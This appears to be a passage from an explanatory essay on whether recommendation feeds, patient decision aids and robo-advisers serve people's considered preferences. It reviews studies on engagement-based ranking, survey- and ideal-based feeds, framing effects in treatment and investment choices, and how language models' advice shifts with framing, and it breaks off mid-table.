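To see whether the same thing happens on a real platform, Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. The 300 Americans they surveyed reported deliberating more over adding a friend than over interacting with a post. This difference appeared on all nine measures and ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations. If people's choices are more biased when they deliberate less, News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

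American participants shared their screens on a video call while research staff recorded the order of the first 60 items and the apparent race of the person behind each one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each friend's post. For the suggested friends, they rated how familiar each person was. In India, the researchers repeated the audit with 200 people and defined the groups by religion, comparing Hindus and Muslims. The table shows how much higher the algorithms ranked people from the user's own group, after allowing for the user's ratings:

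| Country | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 places (standard error 0.21), 662 people | No detectable gap, and probably no more than 0.19 places, 436 people |
| India | 1.11 places (standard error 0.40) | About 0.2 places, but possibly as much as 0.84 |

The American result is clear, but the Indian one is less so, because a gap of 0.84 places for suggested friends would be close to the gap for posts. Even a gap of just over one place out of 60 was enough to lift the own-group posts that users least wanted to see about as high as out-group posts from the next quarter up in their ratings. This is partly because News Feed only loosely followed what users said they wanted.

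Users' own groups accounted for 44.7% of the ten posts they rated most highly, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten posts they had liked, commented on or otherwise reacted to. The last figure comes from a subsample of 104 people. Agan and colleagues call this a possible "double penalty", in which the feed shows fewer out-group posts and users then pass over more of the ones they see.

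One objection is that white users secretly preferred posts from white friends but hid this in their ratings to look good, a tendency called social desirability. News Feed would then be reflecting their real tastes. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race or bias. To hide a preference, participants would also have had to keep a running count of their ratings for each group across as many as 60 posts. And if they were shading their answers, the same bias should have appeared with suggested friends.

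The first two replies are fairly strong, although people can avoid seeming prejudiced without keeping count. The third is weaker because the questions were different. Saying that a stranger is unfamiliar doesn't make anyone look prejudiced, so people had less reason to adjust their answers.

A more serious problem is that the two algorithms differ in much more than how carefully people use them. One ranks posts by people the user already knows, and the other ranks people the user might know. The first can draw on years of likes and comments, and the second on mutual friends. People may also have closer ties with friends from their own group. The researchers found the same gap after excluding family members, but close friends could have a similar effect. They had no access to Facebook's code and accept that the comparison doesn't isolate haste. The film experiment isolates it much better,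 but its results are mixed.

Agan and colleagues published their audits in January 2023, and feeds change constantly, so the audits are now a historical record. Newer audits have mostly examined other questions. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) followed Reddit's popular feed for 11 months to study how posts become popular, and notes that earlier audits often looked for political bias. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compares how prominently the same feed on the social network Bluesky displays posts with identical text by different authors, so differences in what people write can't explain the gaps. This design would have helped in auditing Facebook. Neither study compares feeds trained on quick behaviour with feeds trained on careful behaviour.

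### Haste is not the same as wording

The evidence from film choices and Facebook concerns haste and impulse more than wording, and nobody in these studies read two descriptions of the same option. The experiment on ranking position is closer to a framing experiment, but it changed the order of the posts, not their text. These results therefore don't confirm the second premise of the reflection argument, that people would disregard a frame if they thought about it.

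They do give a separate reason to accept its conclusion. Even someone who thinks it reasonable to let a description affect her choice could object to a feed that keeps her watching for an hour longer than she wanted, or that hides posts by friends she says she wants to hear from. The evidence doesn't show that users would disown their behaviour. Their ratings are stated preferences, and the researchers never showed them the mismatch between those ratings and their clicks and asked which one to follow.

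Haste and framing need different remedies. A platform might reduce the effects of haste by giving more weight to comments than to clicks, or by switching off autoplay. Neither step would do much to reduce framing effects, since people who had to justify their answers to framing problems were as susceptible as those who didn't.

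## What changes when recommendations aim at considered preferences?

Feeds based on what people say they want contain less anger, and recommendations based on people's ideals get fewer clicks but leave people feeling better off. The experiments all replace engagement with another signal, but none measures considered preferences directly, so we have to assume that the signal reflects what people would want after careful thought.

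| Approach | What the system learns from | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys about posts | Whether users say they want to see a post | Users answer honestly and with some thought |
| Ideal preferences | What users say they would ideally want | Users hold these ideals and aren't just naming what sounds good |
| Returns | Whether users keep coming back | The pull of impulse fades faster than the pull of value |
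| Withheld engagement | What users refuse to open | Users look far enough ahead to make refusing worthwhile |
| Written instructions | What users write about their feed | Users can describe what they want, and software can deliver it |

### Asking about each post

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

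| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

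Twitter's own tests found that the algorithm's feed kept people on the site longer than a feed in date order. Yet users only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the date-order feed. So the extra time is a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least in politics.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the survey answers. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and made the new feed from the ten highest scorers. The new feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan content, and more happiness, than the algorithm's selection.

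However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. In the Facebook audits, by contrast, users' ratings favoured their own racial or religious group less than the feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people what they want will not remove it.

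When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed had much less hostility towards the other side and no longer showed more tweets from the reader's own side. But that rule adds the designer's aims to the user's, and a user who enjoys attacks on the other party might object to it. The small pool of tweets may also have exaggerated the tilt towards the reader's own side. About half of the 20 tweets were in the pool because the algorithm predicted they would get engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

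A real platform would also do worse than this simulation, because it would have to predict most answers, while the researchers already had all of them when they ranked the tweets. At the correlation of 0.2 mentioned earlier, and if predictions and answers are linearly related, picking posts by prediction would raise users' ratings only about a fifth as much as picking them by the answers themselves.

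### What people ideally want

People can want to see something and still wish they didn't. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people to rate 52 social media posts about news articles. For each post, people rated on two 100-point scales how much they "actually" wanted to read the article and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers trained one set of models to predict the "actual" ratings and another to predict the "ideal" ratings, using people's responses to other posts.

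In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 posts and then received one recommendation from a set of ten other articles. Depending on the group, it was the article they would most actually want to read according to the models, the one they would most ideally want to read, or a random one. Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model picked different articles:

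| Measure | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ideal-preference models were more likely than the actual-preference models to recommend personal finance tips, and less likely to recommend an article about a celebrity paternity scandal. Fitting recommendations to people's ideals seems to sacrifice fairly little for what it gains. In the training data, the articles picked for people's ideals scored about 15 points higher on the ideal scale than those picked for their actual preferences, and only about 4 points lower on the actual scale.

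The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary feed, because the researchers chose the ten articles partly for how much people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed. Each person also read only one article, and nobody paid for anything. Someone who feels better off after one article on pensions may not feel that way after a month of them.

It is also unclear which algorithm came closer to people's considered preferences. Participants enjoyed the articles fitted to their ideals less, and enjoyment is a good reason to read something. A person who has thought carefully about her evenings might decide to spend some of them on celebrity scandals. The experiment shows that one number can't measure everything people want from a recommendation, since the algorithm fitted to ideals did worse on clicks and enjoyment but better on feeling better off and willingness to pay.

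### Waiting to see who comes back

A system can distinguish impulsive from careful behaviour and still aim at the same target as before. *Clicking, Fast and Slow* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) presents a news recommender with one channel for intuitive clicks and another for analytical ones, which it blends to predict the next click. It predicted clicks better than earlier models did, but it was built only to predict clicks.

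Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, change the target. They start from the two-selves model of impulse and reflection, and propose judging content by whether people return to the platform. The idea is that a useful visit gives someone a lasting reason to come back, while a merely moreish one creates an urge that soon passes. In their model, the rate at which a user visits at time *t* is:

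λ(*t*) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(*t* − *t*′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(*t* − *t*′))]

The first term, μ, is the user's baseline visiting rate. The sum adds two boosts for each past visit (at time *t*′), one from impulse (α₁) and one from value (α₂), and their sizes depend on what the user saw during that visit. The boosts fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the impulsive one is assumed to fade faster.

For example, suppose a visit leads on average to 0.25 further visits through impulse and 0.25 through value, and that impulse fades at rate β₁ = 4 and value at rate β₂ = 1, as in most of the paper's simulations. Right after the visit, impulse adds 1 to the visiting rate and value adds 0.25. One unit of time later, impulse adds about 0.02 and value about 0.09. Immediate return visits would therefore come mostly from impulse, so a system that counted only later ones would mostly measure value.

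Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, both boosts can be inferred from enough data on visits. In their simulations, ranking by the estimated value gave users the highest possible benefit. Ranking by a mix of impulse and value, their stand-in for engagement, gave only about half that benefit once the two conflicted even slightly.

The method fails when both boosts fade at the same rate. The system then cannot distinguish a habit the user values from one she would like to break, and in the simulations the errors became very large. Agarwal and colleagues also leave out long-term addiction, in which people may keep coming back regardless of how good their visits are. This omission is serious because telling impulse from value matters most for heavy users.

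The proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, whereas most feeds adapt to a user's history. The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used 1,024 records of 1,000 visits each for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits, so a platform would have to pool the records of similar users. All the experiments used synthetic data, so nobody has yet tested the central assumption on real people.

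Even if return visits do reveal value, a platform could misuse them. If it simply maximises the number of daily visitors, it can succeed by making each visit leave people with an urge to return that never quite fades.

### Steering a feed by refusing

Users can also try to train the feed by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how hard this is. In his model, a user decides deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long she stays. The algorithm uses information about how different kinds of users behave to recommend whatever it predicts will keep her longest.

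Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works. She also loves a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening for longer. Each calm recommendation is worth 10 to her and each of the singer's is worth 8. She values each future recommendation at a fraction γ of the one before it. If she always accepts the singer, she gets:

8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8 / (1 − γ)

If she refuses once and the algorithm switches to calm music, she gets nothing now and 10 each time after that:

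0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ / (1 − γ)

Refusing is worthwhile only if γ is greater than 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. Here it must be more than 5. In general, if the better item is worth *r*(*b*) and the tempting one *r*(*a*), refusing pays when:

horizon > *r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

This threshold applies when the algorithm recommends the tempting item by default because so many other users prefer it. A user with a shorter horizon accepts whatever the algorithm offers, so nothing causes the algorithm to change.

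A small, costly signal makes steering easier. If the woman can click a button to show that she doesn't want the singer, she can still listen to some of the songs without the algorithm treating this as approval. The table assumes that the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does and that a click costs her 1:

| Value of the singer's music (calm music is worth 10) | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
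|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |

The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly identifies their strategy, and both assumptions favor users. If the algorithm switched only after three refusals, the same calculation would require γ³ to be more than 0.8, which raises the horizon from 5 to about 14. Refusing works worst for people who act on impulse, who need it most, because they are unlikely to plan that far ahead.

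### Feeds that follow instructions

Many platforms already have buttons such as "not interested", but according to Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, users rarely press them and find it hard to tell what effect they have. The researchers built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts in which people write what they want to see more of or avoid. The extension then imitates the viewing behaviour of someone with those preferences, so that YouTube's algorithm adapts, and it also adds and removes videos directly.

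While people scroll, the extension asks them brief questions about borderline videos and shows them summaries of what they have been watching. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, the comparison group had to set their preferences and start the steering themselves. Videos people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with the full system and 20.3% in the comparison group. People revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times with the full system and 0.14 times without the prompts.

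With only seven or eight people in each group, these figures are very uncertain. But the design comes closer than a survey to collecting reconsidered choices, because people see how their viewing differs from their stated wishes and can revise those wishes. People in the comparison group made few revisions, which suggests that providing a settings page alone achieves very little.

People also leave a great deal out when they describe a feed. Someone may ask for funny posts without considering whether sarcasm counts. For *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe a feed of posts from the social network Bluesky. Some then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post to favour or avoid. Others received similar guidance but revised their descriptions alone.

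Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first feed and 23% had no preference. People who revised alone were split almost evenly, so the questions helped more than the extra time did. However, people who answer a model's questions may come to see whatever those questions emphasize as important.

Much larger experiments have used language models to re-rank feeds, but for a different purpose. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of up to six months with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, run during the 2024 US election campaign and for some weeks after it. More than 2,700 of them kept the platforms' default ranking. The rest saw one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive posts, reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both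 parties. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

The people who saw the alternative rankings had not asked for them, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). The decline was largest for the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. A feed can therefore improve on a social measure while its users like it a little less. Stray and colleagues do not test what happens when people choose such a ranking themselves.

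Some researchers let users choose values instead of topics. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes re-ranking people's own X feeds by basic human values and testing whether they could tell the result from their usual feed. This is a useful check that the method works, but users may recognise a re-ranked feed without preferring it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. As their title indicates, they trace the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with. If they are right, changing the formula that combines likes and viewing time won't be enough to fix it.

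### The costs of asking

The few people who answer surveys may differ from the rest. Suppose that 60% of viewers are satisfied with a video, but 3% of dissatisfied viewers answer the survey and only 1% of satisfied ones do. Out of 10,000 viewers, 60 satisfied and 120 dissatisfied people reply, so measured satisfaction is 33%. Research samples have similar problems. Among Milli and colleagues' participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey.

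People may also describe the person they would like to be. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people based on stated values. The paper presents ranking by stated preferences as a promising complement to ranking by engagement. But people who choose serious news for someone else don't have to read it themselves, so their choices may not show what they would want in their own feeds.

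Aspirational answers have some value, since people sometimes want help living up to them. A designer can test them by giving people the feed they asked for and checking some weeks later whether they have kept it. This takes longer than a survey, but it doesn't require a theory of two selves.

The loss of engagement varies widely. Khambatta and colleagues' ideal recommendations reduced the share of people choosing to read by 12 percentage points. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Staff from several large platforms have reported that using surveys about individual posts can make users more likely to stay in the long run. Companies that sell advertising have a reason to resist changes that cut viewing time, but these results suggest the cut need not be large.

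Finally, answers depend on how a question is worded. In Khambatta and colleagues' training data, people gave the articles picked for their ideals an average of 65 when the question said "ideally" and 52 when it said "actually". This isn't strictly a framing effect, because the two words mean different things. But a company that wants a single number has to pick one word, and its choice will change the ranking. Asking the same users "Are you satisfied?" or "Do you want to see more like this?" could also produce different feeds. A platform could test this by asking similar groups different questions and comparing the resulting feeds.

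### What platforms use and what the law requires

Engagement still dominates ranking on the large platforms, according to Milli and colleagues, although many also use predicted survey answers. Instagram and Facebook now let users edit part of what the system has inferred about them. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, a paper from the platforms' owner, Meta, explain how this works:

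1. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words, such as "painting".
2. The system checks each proposed interest against what the user has done, and drops those with too little support.
3. The user sees some of the remaining interests and can add or remove entries. These edits override later inferences until the user changes them.
4. The system looks for videos that match an added interest, raises them in the ranking and may reserve some of the top places for them.
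5. It tracks how many matching videos the user has recently seen, so that one topic doesn't take over the feed.

In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. That is a good result for a description of interests, but a user can agree that she watches a lot of reality television and still want to see less of it. The option to remove an interest therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the list.

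The edits also need substantial support from the rest of the system to affect the feed. Guo and colleagues measured the share of newly added interests that led to at least one matching video later the same day. Removing the dedicated search for matching videos lowered this share by 13.7 percentage points, removing the reserved places lowered it by 11.1 points, and removing the ranking boost lowered it by 8.7 points. A platform could easily offer an editable list that has almost no effect on the feed. Meta's system also keeps the existing ranking models and treats users' reactions to the new videos as ordinary training data, so written preferences adjust a feed that still learns from engagement.

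*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a months-long live test of a system that lets adults in the United States and Canada direct their feed in conversation. Consumption of content on new interests rose by 0.16%, a small but statistically significant gain. About 76% of interactions were with ready-made feedback buttons, so users were mostly picking from words the system offered. The buttons alone increased clicks on the controls by 3.3% but did not significantly improve the quality of the feed, so a company that judged its controls by how often people used them could easily mistake this result for success.

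The law mostly concerns how much control users have over personalisation. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and any options users have for changing those factors. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling the user. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, restricts feeds that use data about users under 18 unless a parent consents, with an exception for material the user has expressly requested. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

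Neither law requires a platform to find out what its users would want on reflection. A platform can meet the European requirement with a feed in date order, which avoids ranking by predicted engagement but also ignores everything users might say about their preferences. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting users instruct their feeds in ordinary language, so that the feeds reflect users' "conscious goals, not just their habitual engagement".

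## How should medical and financial decision aids deal with framing?

Decision aids should describe outcomes in more than one way, and ask again when a person's answer depends on the description. A recommendation feed can draw on many of a user's choices, but a decision aid may be used for only one, such as a choice about surgery or a pension. Medical standards already recommend showing both the chance that an outcome will happen and the chance that it won't, although studies disagree about how this affects choices. Automated financial advisers often base a whole portfolio on a few questionnaire answers, so one answer that a client doesn't hold firmly can change how a lot of money is invested.

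### Survival rates and death rates

The lung cancer results mentioned earlier come from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil and colleagues, 1982), which asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups favoured surgery more when they read survival rates than when they read death rates. The risk of dying during treatment may explain much of this, because switching from radiation to surgery looks more alarming as a rise from 0% to 10% dead than as a fall from 100% to 90% alive.

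Surgery also gained support when McNeil and colleagues named the treatments instead of leaving them anonymous, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving for various periods. These changes affect more than wording, because a name brings in what people already believe about surgery, and an average lifespan gives more weight to the patients who live longest. But anyone who writes a decision aid still has to decide whether to name the treatments and which survival figures to give.

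Later evidence on cancer patients is weak. Van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, reviewed 28 studies and found only three that tested whether describing outcomes in terms of survival or death affected the choice of treatment. All three found an effect, but the reviewers rated them as low quality, and the treatments differed too much to show which way framing generally shifts patients' choices. In one of the three, positive wording increased support for surgery among people who relied on the figures they were given rather than on their own experience. Decision aids encourage people to rely on figures, so these aids could increase the effect of wording.

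Some medical descriptions also leave out facts. If a drug lowers the risk of death from 15% to 12%, a doctor can call this a 20% reduction, a reduction of 3 percentage points, or one life saved for every 33 people treated. The relative reduction would also be 20% if the risk fell from 1.5% to 1.2%, but the drug would then save one life for every 333 people treated. In a study that van de Water and colleagues reviewed, people who saw only the relative reduction were more likely to endorse chemotherapy. The differences in choice disappeared when everyone saw four formats together, but they found the combined version more confusing.

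### What patient decision aids do

A patient decision aid explains the decision, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients decide which of these matter most to them. Under the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a checklist published in 2006, aids should use both positive and negative frames, such as survival rates and death rates. Under a later version, used for scoring aids, they should give balanced information about probabilities to limit framing bias.

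The latest review from Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and compares decision aids with usual care:

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | About 12 points higher out of 100 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 94% more likely |
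| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 75% more likely |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely |
| Regret about the decision | No detectable difference |
| Length of consultation | 1.5 minutes longer if used during it, no detectable difference if used beforehand |

The gain in knowledge is well established. The reviewers had only moderate confidence in the result on whether patients' choices matched their values, which comes from 21 of the trials. That result also depends on the preferences patients stated. If an aid's wording made patients care more about avoiding an operation and also led them to turn one down, their choices would match their values, and the measure would miss the influence of the wording. Because the trials compared whole aids with usual care, they don't show how much balanced figures contributed.

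### Does showing both figures remove the effect?

If every patient sees both the survival rate and the death rate, the choice of treatment no longer depends on which one the doctor mentions. This is an improvement, but presenting both rates can still favour one option.

The combined version produced in-between choices in the studies by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky and by Druckman, but not in some other experiments. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* found that people who saw both rates or only survival rates leaned more towards surgery than people who saw only death rates. Similarly, a 1989 study in van de Water and colleagues' review found that people considered a more effective but more toxic treatment less desirable under the negative wording than under the positive or combined wording.

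The combined version therefore works as a third frame, and its effect may not fall halfway between those of the other two. Order may be one reason, since "65 out of 100 patients are alive after a year and 35 have died" still starts with the good news. A hospital could test this by reversing the order for half its patients. If the order matters, the aid could ask patients which option they lean toward after each version and point out any conflict before they decide.

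Patients' preferences are a poor guide to which figure to show. In one small study in the same review, 25 of 26 patients preferred positive wording. In another, 43% preferred positive wording, 33% preferred negative wording and the rest had no preference. People can reasonably want their doctor to sound hopeful, but hearing only survival rates may change a patient's choice without the patient knowing why.

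### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

An automated financial adviser, or robo-adviser, usually starts with a risk questionnaire. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) describes one from the American brokerage Charles Schwab. Two of its seven questions ask when the client will need the money. The other five ask about investment knowledge, willingness to take risks, past investments, how the client would react to a loss, and which mix of risk and return is acceptable. The answers produce a time score and a risk score, which together place the client in a category such as "moderate" or "moderately aggressive". The category guides how much to put in stocks.

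Such a score ranks clients from cautious to bold, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that economic theory needs an actual number for risk aversion, which has to come from choices between gambles. The standard formula is:

share in stocks = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is how much more stocks earn than a safe investment, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation of stock returns. Suppose stocks earn 5 percentage points more on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. The variance is then 0.2² = 0.04.

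To measure risk aversion, an adviser could offer an even chance of doubling the client's retirement income or cutting it. One version asks how much of her income she would need to keep if things went badly, and another asks how much she could bear to lose. In this invented example, she answers "two-thirds" to the first and "15%" to the second:

| Question | Largest cut she accepts | Implied risk aversion | Share in stocks | Stocks in a $200,000 account |
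|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much must you keep? | 33% | 2 | 62.5% | $125,000 |
| How much could you lose? | 15% | 5 | 25% | $50,000 |

The third column uses *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ) as the value of an income of *c*, where γ is risk aversion. With γ = 2, that value is −1/*c*. If her present income is 1, keeping it is worth −1, and the gamble is worth ½ × (−1/2) + ½ × (−3/2) = −1, so she is indifferent between the two.

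Of the two possible mistakes, holding too much in stocks would cost her more. If her risk aversion is really 5, holding 62.5% in stocks instead of 25% is as bad for her as losing about 1.4% of her savings, or $2,800, a year. Even holding no stocks would be better for her than holding 62.5%. If her risk aversion is really 2, holding 25% instead of 62.5% is as bad as losing only about 0.6% a year.

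Some newer designs avoid the questionnaire. In *PreFER* (2026), clients score possible investments, and the system infers their risk aversion from the scores. It can do this because each level of risk aversion implies a different strategy in its model. *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024) has people choose between two options at a time, and reports that their answers sometimes contradict each other. Both methods still depend on how the options are described.

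### How stable are clients' answers?

People often change their answers even when the wording stays the same. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a national survey that asked 3,712 Americans in 2007, and again in 2009, the same question about how much financial risk they were willing to take. There were four possible answers, and 41% of people changed theirs. The financial crisis probably changed some people's attitudes, but the average answer barely moved. When answers are this unstable, wording could easily affect them.

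Charts can have a similar influence. *Effect of uncertainty visualizations on myopic loss aversion and equity premium puzzle* (2021) describes work by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, who found that people's willingness to take risks with retirement money depends on how a chart displays returns. One reason is that losses are more frequent over short periods. In the example above, stocks would do worse than the safe investment in about 40% of single years but only about 9% of 30-year periods (treating the years as independent and ignoring compounding). A chart of one-year returns and a chart of 30-year returns would both be accurate, but the 30-year chart is more useful to someone who won't touch the money for 30 years.

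Regulators require financial advice to be suitable. According to Bakshi and colleagues, this means in practice that advice must follow from what clients say about their goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk, and that advisers must collect reliable information and check it for consistency. In 2017, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggested that robo-advisers alert clients whose answers seem inconsistent and invite them to reconsider. European guidance warns firms against questionnaire layouts that steer the client. But if a questionnaire words each question only one way, a client's answers can pass a consistency check and still depend on the wording.

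### Asking clients to reconsider

Robo-advisers could adapt the procedure that Benjamin and colleagues tried with students at Cornell:

1. Ask about the same investment choice in two ways, such as money kept and money lost, with other questions in between.
2. If the answers imply different levels of risk aversion, show them together with the portfolios they lead to.
3. Ask whether the client wants the same answer to both, and let her keep both if she prefers.
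4. Build the portfolio from the revised answer. If she keeps both, show her the range of portfolios that fit.

The main drawback is the time required. The students' surveys took between 53 and 73 minutes on average, and each session paid $40.25. Few people would spend an hour signing up for an investment app, but an adviser who needs only one number could ask far fewer questions. The example above suggests that even an hour could be worthwhile for someone with $200,000 in savings if it prevented a mistake worth $2,800 a year. Benjamin and colleagues think many clients would rather reconsider a choice than simply have to make it again.

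The procedure made the students' answers much less noisy. In a statistical model of their choices, the variance of the random error fell by about 70% between the start of the first session and the end of the second. Average risk aversion did not clearly change, which is puzzling because the students chose the riskier options more often as they went on.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to the gambles they used. According to their model, the typical student was risk-tolerant enough to prefer the riskier option in every gamble. Most mistakes therefore made students look more cautious than they were, and correcting them led to riskier choices without any change in underlying attitudes. The estimates are imprecise, and the explanation depends on the model being right. The students' estimated risk aversion was only about 0.67. At that value, the formula above would have them borrow money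 to put 188% of their savings in stocks, so an adviser shouldn't feed answers to hypothetical questions straight into a formula.

Individual choices can change a lot even when the average stays stable. Kimball wrote in a blog post about the study, *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*, that grouping two risks together or separating them affected people's choices in ways that varied from person to person, with little systematic effect on risk aversion. A client receives her own portfolio, not the average one, so she can still benefit from reconsidering her choices. The study didn't compare gain and loss wording, which could shift the average because it moves most people's choices in the same direction in the disease problem.

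### Defaults and other unavoidable frames

An adviser can ask a question in two ways, but a pension plan needs a single default for workers who never answer. At the firm Goldin and Reck studied, far more employees were in the plan under automatic enrolment than under a sign-up rule, so neither rule is neutral.

Supporters of libertarian paternalism, which means steering people while leaving them free to choose otherwise, argue that some frame is unavoidable, so someone must choose it. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* disputes part of their case. It denies that description invariance, making the same choice however the options are described, is a general rule of rational behaviour. If that is right, following a default may be sensible, though an employer still has to choose which default to set.

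One approach is to choose the default that does the least harm when it is wrong. Suppose that half the workers have a risk aversion of 2 and half have 5, and that the employer can't tell them apart. Their ideal shares in stocks are 62.5% and 25%. The default that does the least harm on average is about 36%, below the midpoint of 44%, because too much risk hurts the cautious workers more than too little hurts the others. The employer could estimate the mix by putting a sample of workers through the reconsideration procedure, so only those workers would have to spend the hour it takes.

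Leland, Schneider and Wilcox propose a formal definition of a "transparent" frame for choices involving risk and an algorithm for constructing it. They prove that this frame is unique, so a company that adopted the method couldn't pick whichever layout sold the most. However, the method may not settle whether to describe an outcome as money kept or money lost.

Companies can also choose a different frame for each customer. Bösch, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing*, ran two experiments with 41,207 customers of a European retirement savings company. All received a reminder that they could still make tax-deductible contributions. One version told them to "avoid losing valuable tax benefits" and had a red chart, while the other told them to "benefit from tax advantages" and had a grey one. On average, the two versions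 worked about equally well.

The researchers then trained a model on the first experiment to predict which version would work better for each person, and tested its predictions on the second. They estimate that matching messages to customers would raise the share who contribute from 4.5% to 6.9%, compared with sending everyone the loss version. Nobody received a matched message, so they estimated this from the randomised data. Many of these customers may be glad to save more. But the model is designed to increase contributions, and a company could use the same method to sell a bad product to the people most easily swayed by its wording.

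### Chatbots as advisers

Medical chatbots can change the care patients receive. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a medical chatbot. Using it reduced the chance of getting a prescription by 27 percentage points, increased diagnostic testing by 16 points and reduced return visits within two weeks by 7 points. Effects this large mean that a frame the chatbot passes on could alter someone's care, although the experiment wasn't about framing.

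The user's wording often affects the advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 240 problems about health, money, careers and legal rights. One version of each problem stated the chance of success, and another stated the chance of failure. The models could recommend the action, advise against it or say they were uncertain. The wording changed the answer in 32% of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and in fewer than 1% of cases the answer went from recommending the action to advising against it. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success but advised against the action when it read the chance of failure.

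Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on three of the models:

| What the model received | Share of cases where wording changed the advice |
|---|---|
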